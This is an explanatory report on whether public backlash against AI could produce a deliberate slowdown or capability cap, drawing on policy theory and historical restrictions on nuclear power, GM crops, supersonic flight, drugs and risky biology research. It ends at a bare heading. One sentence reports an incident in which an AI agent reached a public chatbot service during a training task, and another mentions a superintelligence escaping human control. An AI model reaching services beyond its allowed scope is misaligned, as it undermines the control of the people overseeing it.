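# Could public backlash slow AI development? Accidents, misuse, military abuse and job loss as triggers for capability caps

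## What would count as a slowdown, and how could backlash cause one?

Public backlash against artificial intelligence (AI) is organised or widespread opposition that puts pressure on companies or governments. In the United States, it became obvious during 2026. The Axios article *An AI hate wave is here* cited an Economist/YouGov poll in which over 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In other YouGov polling, the share of respondents with negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. People elsewhere are more hopeful. In Stanford data cited in the same article, 59% of respondents worldwide expected more good than harm from AI in 2025, up from 55% the year before.

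A deliberate slowdown is a decision by companies or governments to develop more capable AI later than they could. Delays caused by a chip shortage or a dead end in research don't count, even if they last as long, because nobody chose them. Public opposition to a technology doesn't by itself stop it, and nobody yet knows whether opposition to AI, or a disaster that strengthened it, could cause a deliberate slowdown.

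Some of the people who build AI now ask for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." In November, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human abilities in most fields.

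The argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By late 2026 these can work as agents, using software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction, and they help build their successors. METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI.

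### What counts as slowing down

News coverage tends to describe very different measures as "slowing AI", only some of which would delay the next frontier model.

One kind of slowdown is a pause that a company imposes on itself. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve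 human control* (Anews, 2026) describes a post in which OpenAI said it had stopped training and testing its most capable models in September for safety and security work. As background to that pause, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, cites TechCrunch's account of a string of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. A voluntary pause binds only the company that declares it, and that company decides when it ends.

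A use restriction limits who may use an existing AI system, or for what, but leaves development free. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) gives as examples the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which regulates how employers use AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires automated accounts to identify themselves. The paper also connects rules of this type to high-profile incidents of discrimination, opacity and surveillance, so something like backlash did produce law in these cases. But making an employer change its hiring software doesn't delay the next frontier model.

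Limits on data centres, which house the chips that train and run AI, are harder to classify. Earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium (a temporary halt) on new ones, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Local opposition has probably mattered more so far. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from communities, according to Heatmap Pro figures cited by Axios, and Morgan Stanley's analysts described public pushback as an emerging "binding constraint". However, a cancelled project is not a legal limit, since the developer can try the next county. Even a national limit would affect capability only indirectly, by making computing scarce, and a company could respond by serving fewer customers while training the same model.

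The last two measures do aim at development, and one American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, contains both. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes its terms. The first part is a moratorium under which companies could not train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. "Advanced" generally means trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, an imperfect proxy for capability.

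The second part would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is a capability cap, meaning a binding limit on how capable AI systems may become, or on an input such as computing that stands in for capability. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, when the Congress elected in November convenes.

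A moratorium and a cap can be hard to tell apart in practice. A halt on training above 10²⁵ operations is a cap while it lasts, and the difference is what would end it. Amodei's proposal falls somewhere between the two. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, yet he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", as WPXI reports. OpenAI's proposed limits would also rise as safeguards improve. InfoCom points out that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do, so for now nothing would make the proposed cap binding.

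Slowdowns differ in length as well as kind. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. Slowdowns of six weeks and of many years are both deliberate, but evidence that public pressure can produce the first is only weak evidence that it can produce the second.

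### How a disaster turns into law

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) gives a simple account of how backlash works, in which advocates promise wide benefits from a new tool, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers respond with new oversight. Its examples are cars, television and the internet. This seems fair as a rough history of regulation, but it doesn't explain why some harms produce a law within a year or two while others produce decades of argument. "Oversight" in this account also covers everything from a labelling rule to a ban.

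The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that calls attention to a problem, though he also let it cover a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) considers Kingdon's idea too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes a narrower definition from Birkland's earlier work. By that definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, harms or could harm a definable place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at virtually the same time. Birkland built his theory on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, the four types of event in his book *After Disaster*. He speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a given disaster will get.

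Attention alone doesn't make policy. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises Kingdon's framework, in which three streams run through politics more or less independently. The problem stream holds the issues competing for policymakers' notice. The policy stream holds the remedies that officials, academics and campaigners have worked out, often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes the national mood, the strength of interest groups and which party governs. Occasionally there is a short period, called a policy window, when someone can join the three streams. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They put time, energy and money into attaching their favoured remedy to whatever problem has just become urgent.

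Advocates may need to prepare a solution before a problem gets attention, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Most opportunities to change policy still pass unused. On this account, the superintelligence bill is a solution prepared in advance, and the long odds it faced in September 2026 are a poor guide to its chances in the week after a catastrophe.

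The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also seize the agenda, but they do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues (2021) explain that on highly divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem and its own solution, partly to crowd out the other. They add that a single event tends not to create an opportunity for policy change, which comes instead as experience of the same problem accumulates.

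Blame also matters, because those responsible for a disaster can shift culpability from human failing to chance if they can present it as unforeseeable. Some harms never arrive as an event. The same article's main case is COVID-19, which began slowly and lasted a long time. It finds that the pandemic dominated Congress and the media but did not fit Birkland's definition and, by the time of writing, had not prompted robust lessons for similar hazards. Politicians usually learn of such problems through indicators, meaning statistics that get worse. An AI accident would probably behave more like an oil spill, and job loss more like a pandemic.

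Kingdon's framework is more useful as a checklist than as a forecasting method. He designed it to explain how issues reach the agenda, which is an earlier and easier step than passing a law. A 2016 review of more than 300 articles also found that researchers who use the framework share its terms but define them differently. AI researchers have a related idea, the "warning shot", which is a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act.

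### Five conditions

Given the politics of disasters and the differences between the measures above, backlash has to clear five hurdles before it produces a lasting limit on AI development.

1. People must see the harm. A sudden disaster in one place does well on this count. Fraud spread thinly over millions of victims does badly, however large the total.
2. They must blame the technology. If they blame a criminal user or one careless company, the natural response is a prosecution, a lawsuit or a new chief executive.
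3. A remedy with backers must be ready. Somebody has to have drafted it, and enough people with power have to want it before attention moves elsewhere.
4. The remedy must limit development. A ban on AI in hiring or in weapons might be an excellent law and still leave companies free to train whatever they like.
5. The limit must hold against rivals and over time. A cap that one country adopts may only hand the lead to another, and a later legislature can repeal a cap that an earlier one passed in a panic.

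The first three come more or less directly from Kingdon and Birkland. The other two are specific to a cap, and the simple account of backlash skips them. A terrible accident could lead to hearings, public anger and a major new statute. That would be a complete success by the standards of agenda-setting research, but the statute could still restrict how AI is used without capping its capabilities.

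Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a serious AI accident happens, and give the five conditions these chances of being met, in order: 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The numbers are invented and carry no evidence about AI. Then

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024,

or about 2%. None of the five figures looks hopeless alone. Making the harm certain to be visible, by raising the first from 0.8 to 1, lifts the result only to 3%. Doubling the fourth, from 0.3 to 0.6, lifts it to nearly 5%. If the fourth were 0.03, so that legislators almost always reached for use restrictions, the result would fall to about a quarter of one percent, and no amount of public anger could repair that.

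The five conditions are not independent, so each figure being multiplied has to be the chance that a condition holds *given that the ones before it hold*. A disaster grave enough for everyone to see would probably also win support for a remedy and make rival governments more willing to cooperate. If such an event raised all five figures to 0.8, the product would be about 33%, nearly fourteen times the first result. Averaging over small and large accidents can hide this effect, and a few very bad events may well account for most of the chance of a cap.

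If each accident has a 2.4% chance of leading to a lasting cap, ten independent accidents would give about a 22% chance of at least one such cap, and thirty would give about 52%. These figures are too high if the same obstacle could block a cap every time. For example, suppose the fifth condition depends on whether China and the United States would ever accept the same limit, and the chance that they would is 40%. Thirty accidents would then give about a 34% chance of a lasting cap, and no number of further accidents could raise it above 40%.

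## When have accidents and public opposition held back a technology?

Nobody can measure the five chances in that arithmetic for AI, but older technologies show how governments have met some of the conditions before. Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and supersonic airliners all faced organised opposition, and governments restricted each of them for years. Because all three were restricted, they can't show how often restriction happens, and air crashes and chemical leaks have killed many people without stopping aviation or the chemical industry. The three cases are better evidence of how much an accident or scare contributed to the restrictions.

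### Three Mile Island and the American reactor halt

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania. The accident injured nobody, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account. American nuclear power stopped growing at about this time. The association records that no company started building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013, so new projects had stopped two years before the accident, which people usually blame for the end of growth.

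Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, tracked when each American reactor received its construction permit and when its owner finished or abandoned it. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979. The last order dates from 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, added that the nuclear industry worldwide was also in economic difficulty before the Fukushima accident.

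The industry's trouble began when growth in electricity demand slowed. Until the early 1970s, American electricity use grew by about 7% a year, and utilities ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. By the end of September 1974, utilities had already deferred construction of 70 reactors they had ordered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Utilities normally want 15–20% more capacity than their peak demand, but Koomey and Hultman found that the national surplus was between 30% and 41% from 1975 to 1984. Interest rates then peaked at about 20% around the time of the accident, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for years.

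Cancellation counts from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1982) allow a rough check on the accident's effect, though they cover only plants with a formal application before the commission.

| Fiscal year | Plants cancelled | Of these, already had a construction permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5 | 2 |
| 1976 | 2 | 0 |
| 1977 | 4 | 2 |
| 1978 | 9 | 0 |
| 1979 | 11 | 1 |
| 1980 | 10 | 1 |
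| 1981 | 10 | 5 |
| 1982 (to 31 December 1981) | 4 | 4 |

The accident happened in the middle of fiscal 1979. Cancellations had already jumped to nine the year before and stayed near that level afterwards, so the totals show no sharp break. But utilities began cancelling more reactors that already had permits. They cancelled only six in the six years to 1980, then nine in the next fifteen months. New safety rules could explain this, because altering a half-built reactor is expensive, but so could interest rates, and the table doesn't distinguish between them.

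The utilities' own explanations support this. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them, according to *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) by the Energy Information Administration, the Energy Department's statistical agency. Utilities often gave more than one reason for a cancellation. They cited lower demand forecasts for about half of the reactors, trouble raising capital for 44, and changing or uncertain regulation for 37. State authorities blocked another six by refusing certificates. Because utilities would rather blame regulators than their own forecasts, the agency checked these reasons against industry data. It concluded that regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant, though it could add enough cost and delay to make coal look cheaper.

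Weak demand was only part of the reason utilities cancelled reactors. Over the same decade, they cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Reactors took longer to build and cost more, and their final cost was hard to predict. Safety rules added to the delays, costs and uncertainty, and had been tightening for years before the 1979 accident as operating experience exposed new problems. In 1976 California banned new nuclear sites until reprocessing and waste disposal were resolved. So the 40% figure largely rules out the accident as a cause of the early cancellations, but not public opposition.

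The direct official response to Three Mile Island was a ten-month moratorium on new operating licences, followed by a rule requiring each plant to have an approved evacuation plan before it could get one. Judged by the five conditions, this response was quick and effective, but short. The longer-lasting damage was probably to trust. Koomey and Hultman note that the industry had assured the public that such an accident couldn't happen. Trout (2025) similarly warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the whole industry's reputation.

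*Or: how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* argues the opposite, that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. It estimates that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. That total depends on an expansion of roughly the scale of the old goal of 1,000 plants by 2000, which utilities were backing away from well before the accident. The boom was already over by the time of the accident, though the accident may well have stopped some half-built plants and made a revival harder.

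The halt left finished reactors in place. In 2021 the United States still had 93, which produced nearly 20% of its electricity, according to the IAEA's *United States of America*. The US government is now trying to make reactors easier to build. Neenan (2026), in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, reports that a December 2026 law revises nuclear licensing, and that Trump contrasted China's 11 new nuclear plants in four years with a single American one.

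### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the cost of closing reactors

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was a far worse accident, and countries responded to it in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, kept building. Even at Chernobyl, the undamaged reactors went back into service, and the last of them ran until December 2000. Every government in Europe faced the same disaster at virtually the same time, so the differences must come mostly from domestic politics and the other fuels available to each country.

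Japan's shutdown after the Fukushima meltdowns of March 2011 was much larger. The country had 54 reactors, which had supplied nearly 30% of its electricity. Japanese reactors have to stop for regular inspections, and after the accident, local leaders were unwilling to let them start again. By May 2012 all of them were off, without a law ordering a full shutdown. Two ran for about a year from that July, and then Japan had no nuclear power until August 2015, when the first reactor restarted under new safety standards.

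Germany phased out nuclear power by law. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens legislated a gradual phase-out in 2002, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in late 2010. Within days of Fukushima, she suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. That summer, parliament set closing dates for the rest. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because a phase-out had already been law once, a party and a mass movement supported it, and the accident opened a policy window. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, after the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed their closure by only a few months.

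*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) links higher electricity prices in Japan to additional deaths from cold. When utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels, prices rose by up to 38%, with larger increases in regions that had relied more on reactors. The paper uses these regional differences to estimate how much less electricity people used, and then how many more died in very cold weather, when heating protects people. It estimates at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

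The paper concludes that ending nuclear production killed more people than the accident did, but that depends on which deaths are counted. Radiation killed few people, if any, but Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of evacuation and displacement, some of them due to the earthquake and tsunami. That total is higher than the paper's estimate for the 21 cities and is about half of its national extrapolation. The government was also urging households to save electricity, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of prices, but the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

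*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates that the phase-out cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution from coal plants. The authors trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants and used it to predict how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version of the paper estimated about 1,100 additional deaths a year. The phase-out also reduced accident risk and nuclear waste, but the authors argue that one would have to overestimate accident risk greatly for those benefits to outweigh the costs. A defender of the phase-out could reply that it helped build the political coalition for wind and solar power. If so, part of Germany's renewable capacity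 should be counted among the benefits of the phase-out.

Neither death toll became a focusing event. Nobody can name the person who died because a coal plant ran for an extra hour, so deaths caused by a restriction put much less pressure on a government than deaths caused by an accident. A country could therefore restrict a technology too much for years without a backlash against the restriction.

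### Europe's unofficial halt on modified crops

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops after a series of unrelated food scares, although no disaster had involved the crops themselves. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal brain disease in humans. American shipments containing modified soybeans reached Europe later that year. In 1999 Belgium discovered that dioxin had contaminated its animal feed. Both scares made official assurances about food less credible, and campaigners against modified crops had been questioning those assurances.

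European law already required approval for each new genetically modified crop, and member governments voted on the applications. They approved no more after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. Because approval required a large majority, the five governments had enough votes to block it. The result was a moratorium, although no legislature ever passed one.

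The halt ended in May 2004, once the labelling and tracing rules were in force and the European Commission had approved a modified sweetcorn for sale as food. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006, two years after the halt ended, a WTO panel found that the European Union had operated a general de facto moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which had unduly delayed the handling of applications. It also ruled against separate bans in six member states because they weren't based on a proper risk assessment. The panel didn't decide whether modified crops were safe, and it left the European approval system in place.

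The European Union resumed approving modified crops for import but approved almost none for planting. An insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 remained almost the only modified crop that European farmers grew, mostly in Spain. A 2015 law let member states ban cultivation without showing a safety risk, and more than half of them used it. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe.

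Europe kept genetically modified crops out of its own fields, where people could see them and activists sometimes tore them up, but it didn't slow their development much elsewhere. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares of them in 1998, 81 million in 2004 and 190 million in 2019, according to the International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, which promotes the crops. European livestock farmers also kept feeding their animals imported modified soy.

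### A speed limit for airliners

The American ban on supersonic flight over land is the closest of these cases to a capability cap, because it sets a level of performance that civil aircraft may not exceed. In 1963 the government had committed to building a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* describes how opponents stopped the project.

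An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people under its path hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for six months. It received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 damage claims. The share of residents who felt more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%, while the share who thought they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%. The FAA presented the 73% as good news, but the trend suggested that people were not getting used to the noise. The dispute over damage claims also turned one of aviation's strongest supporters in the Senate against the supersonic airliner.

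In 1967 the physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom to oppose the American supersonic airliner programme. The League had only about 230 members by June and couldn't have stopped the programme alone, but environmental organisations joined the opposition, atmospheric scientists warned about damage to the ozone layer, and economists doubted that the aircraft would ever pay for itself. Congress cut off funding in 1971, which ended the programme because it depended on public money. The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after the American airliner had already been cancelled.

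The ban on civil supersonic flight limits speed, although the public's complaint was about noise. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 couldn't identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. The agency therefore prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special authorisation. Speed was easy to check, so it served as a proxy for noise. A cap on AI training compute would likewise use something easy to check as a proxy for harms that are hard to measure and control.

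The overland speed limit was a crude proxy for noise. It left anyone free to design a faster aircraft, and Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it flew mostly over oceans, without the overland American routes that might have made it a better business. The FAA had said in 1973 that quieter supersonic flight might one day be possible. It explored new noise standards for supersonic aircraft in 1986 and proposed some in 1990, but withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic rules, but the overland limit stayed in place.

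Repeal is now close but not complete. An executive order of June 2025 required the FAA to lift the ban by 3 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency missed that date and published a proposal in July 2026, which would let airliners exceed Mach 1 if their sonic boom raised air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times that limit. Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that pilots would meet the limit by using altitude, speed and weather to bend the boom back into the sky, as the company Boom Supersonic did in a 2025 test.

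The House passed a bill to the same effect in March 2026. The public comment period ended on 17 August, and a week later the law firm DLA Piper (2026) still described the prohibition as current law. In late November the FAA was still considering the change, according to AVweb's *Texas, New Mexico Spaceports Propose 250-Mile Supersonic Flight Corridor*. NASA has yet to fly its quiet X-59 over communities to find out how people react, according to The News International's *NASA's X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida*. The government may therefore lift the ban before it has a modern equivalent of the Oklahoma City survey.

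### Thalidomide and the licensing of drugs

A terrible harm can also lead to stricter approval rules instead of a ban. Thalidomide, a sedative that a German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide before it was withdrawn in 1961. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve it. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years on a drug bill that had stalled. Newspaper coverage of Kelsey's story in July 1962 revived the bill, and it became law that October. It required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the agency's explicit approval before selling it.

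Drug development continued, though perhaps more slowly. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Critics answered that the decline had begun before the law, and that some of the drugs that never reached the market would have been useless. As with Three Mile Island, the slowdown may have started before the event usually blamed for it.

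### What made restriction possible

In each of these cases, people could refuse the technology without giving up much they already had. Utilities could burn coal and gas, farmers could plant ordinary maize, and airlines could fly below the speed of sound. Where substitutes were poor, as in France, governments kept the technology. AI looks similarly easy to restrict, at least at first, because users could keep the current models while companies waited to build the next one. That becomes less true if businesses and armies come to depend on regular improvements.

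The technologies also affected particular places. Reactors and fields of genetically modified maize had neighbours, and sonic booms from supersonic aircraft could be heard across whole cities, so opponents knew where to protest and which officials to press. Data centres have neighbours too, and local resistance to them has already been effective. A training run is much harder to oppose locally, because it makes no distinctive noise and the company can move it to another state.

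Having an approval system already in place may have mattered most. American regulators could withhold operating licences, European governments could vote against new crops, and Japanese local leaders could leave a reactor switched off after an inspection. None of them needed a new law, so a halt could begin while the public was still alarmed. The FAA could also set a speed limit under its existing powers. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, American AI companies needed no federal licence to train a frontier model. The bill therefore has to create a department before anyone can approve or refuse anything, and AI's opponents need a majority in Congress, whereas opponents of new crops in Europe needed only a blocking minority.

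Approval systems also help a restriction to survive, because it stays in force until somebody acts to end it. The supersonic ban outlasted Concorde and ten presidencies. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a lasting limit on AI, since the fifth condition may be easier to meet at home than it looks. These cases are less encouraging about foreign rivals. American airspace and European farmland were worth restricting even if other countries did nothing, because the restrictions immediately stopped most of the noise or planting that people objected to. A ban on AI in one country would give its people much less protection against a superintelligence that escapes human control if another country kept building.

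## When have scientists or states limited a capability itself?

The American speed limit for airliners left engineers free to design faster aircraft. A cap on AI capabilities would have to apply earlier, to the work that makes a system more powerful. Scientists and governments have occasionally restricted similar work in other fields. Biologists have suspended experiments that might have produced more dangerous microbes, and the nuclear powers have limited the tests they used to develop bombs.

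### The halt on recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA, and get bacteria to copy it. Some were uneasy because the bacterium they normally used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No accident had happened, and the signatories admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique.

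Many scientists protested the halt, but they all observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Scientists had already heard the case against precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Francis Black of Yale told a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards that safety measures would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer. He thought researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

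In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the halt should continue. They replaced it with graded containment, in which the safeguards for each experiment had to match its estimated danger. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still deferred a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants expected to revise the rules as they learned more.

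The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. Biological containment had three levels, and the middle one required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Using weaker bacteria could justify less demanding physical safeguards, so biologists who wanted to do more experiments had a reason to work on safety first.

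The NIH soon loosened the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) reports that the NIH first revised them in 1978, after officials concluded that the original version was unnecessarily strict. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. The same year David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-wrote a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

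All this probably delayed biology only briefly. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to the memoir of NIH director Donald Fredrickson, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set research back by two or three years at most. But Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar rules had hampered efforts to determine the actual risks. A halt on AI development could have the same drawback if researchers need more capable models to find out how such models fail.

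### Cambridge's moratorium

Public opposition to recombinant DNA grew after the scientists had restrained themselves. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings. In July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written by activists who wanted a much broader halt, objected that experiments in the lower categories were continuing at Harvard and MIT. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

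Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that residents had taken the scientists' caution as an admission that the research was dangerous. If AI companies pause training for safety reasons, the public may draw the same conclusion, so voluntary restraint could cause backlash as well as result from it.

The council also appointed a board of residents, none of them biology researchers, who heard both sides over four months. They recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. In February 1977 the council unanimously agreed, and even the mayor, who had wanted a ban, voted for the ordinance, The Harvard Crimson reported. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and about 130 companies now hold permits for biological research there.

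Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, and none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. One proposal called for a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without a statute by withholding grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried the technique on two patients without authorisation in 1980, the NIH penalised him through his funding. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. No government agency funds a comparable share of frontier AI research, so AI regulators would need another way to make developers comply.

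### Two pauses on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus more harmful or more transmissible, usually to learn which mutations could start a pandemic. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this work in January 2012 and later extended it to about a year.

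The American government imposed its own pause in October 2014. It stopped new federal funding for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals, and asked scientists already funded for such work to pause voluntarily. Earlier that year, staff at a federal laboratory had risked exposure to live anthrax, and government scientists had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither incident involved such gain-of-function research, but both damaged confidence in laboratory safety, much as mad cow disease had damaged confidence in food safety in Europe.

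The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for experiments likely to create or enhance a potential pandemic virus. By early 2019 the department had approved work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. Like the recombinant DNA halt, the pause led to case-by-case approval, but it lasted three years instead of seven months.

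COVID-19 revived the opposition because many Americans suspected the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. He also suspended federally funded research of this kind in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. The White House missed the order's 120-day deadline for that policy. For research without federal funding, Trump asked only for a strategy.

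The origin of COVID-19 was still in dispute when Trump signed the order. So people may not need proof that a technology caused a disaster before they support restricting it, which would make the second of the five conditions, blame, somewhat easier to meet. But the order again worked mainly through federal funding, and officials had to judge experiments by their expected results. Predicting results would be harder for AI regulators, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

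### Fallout and the test bans

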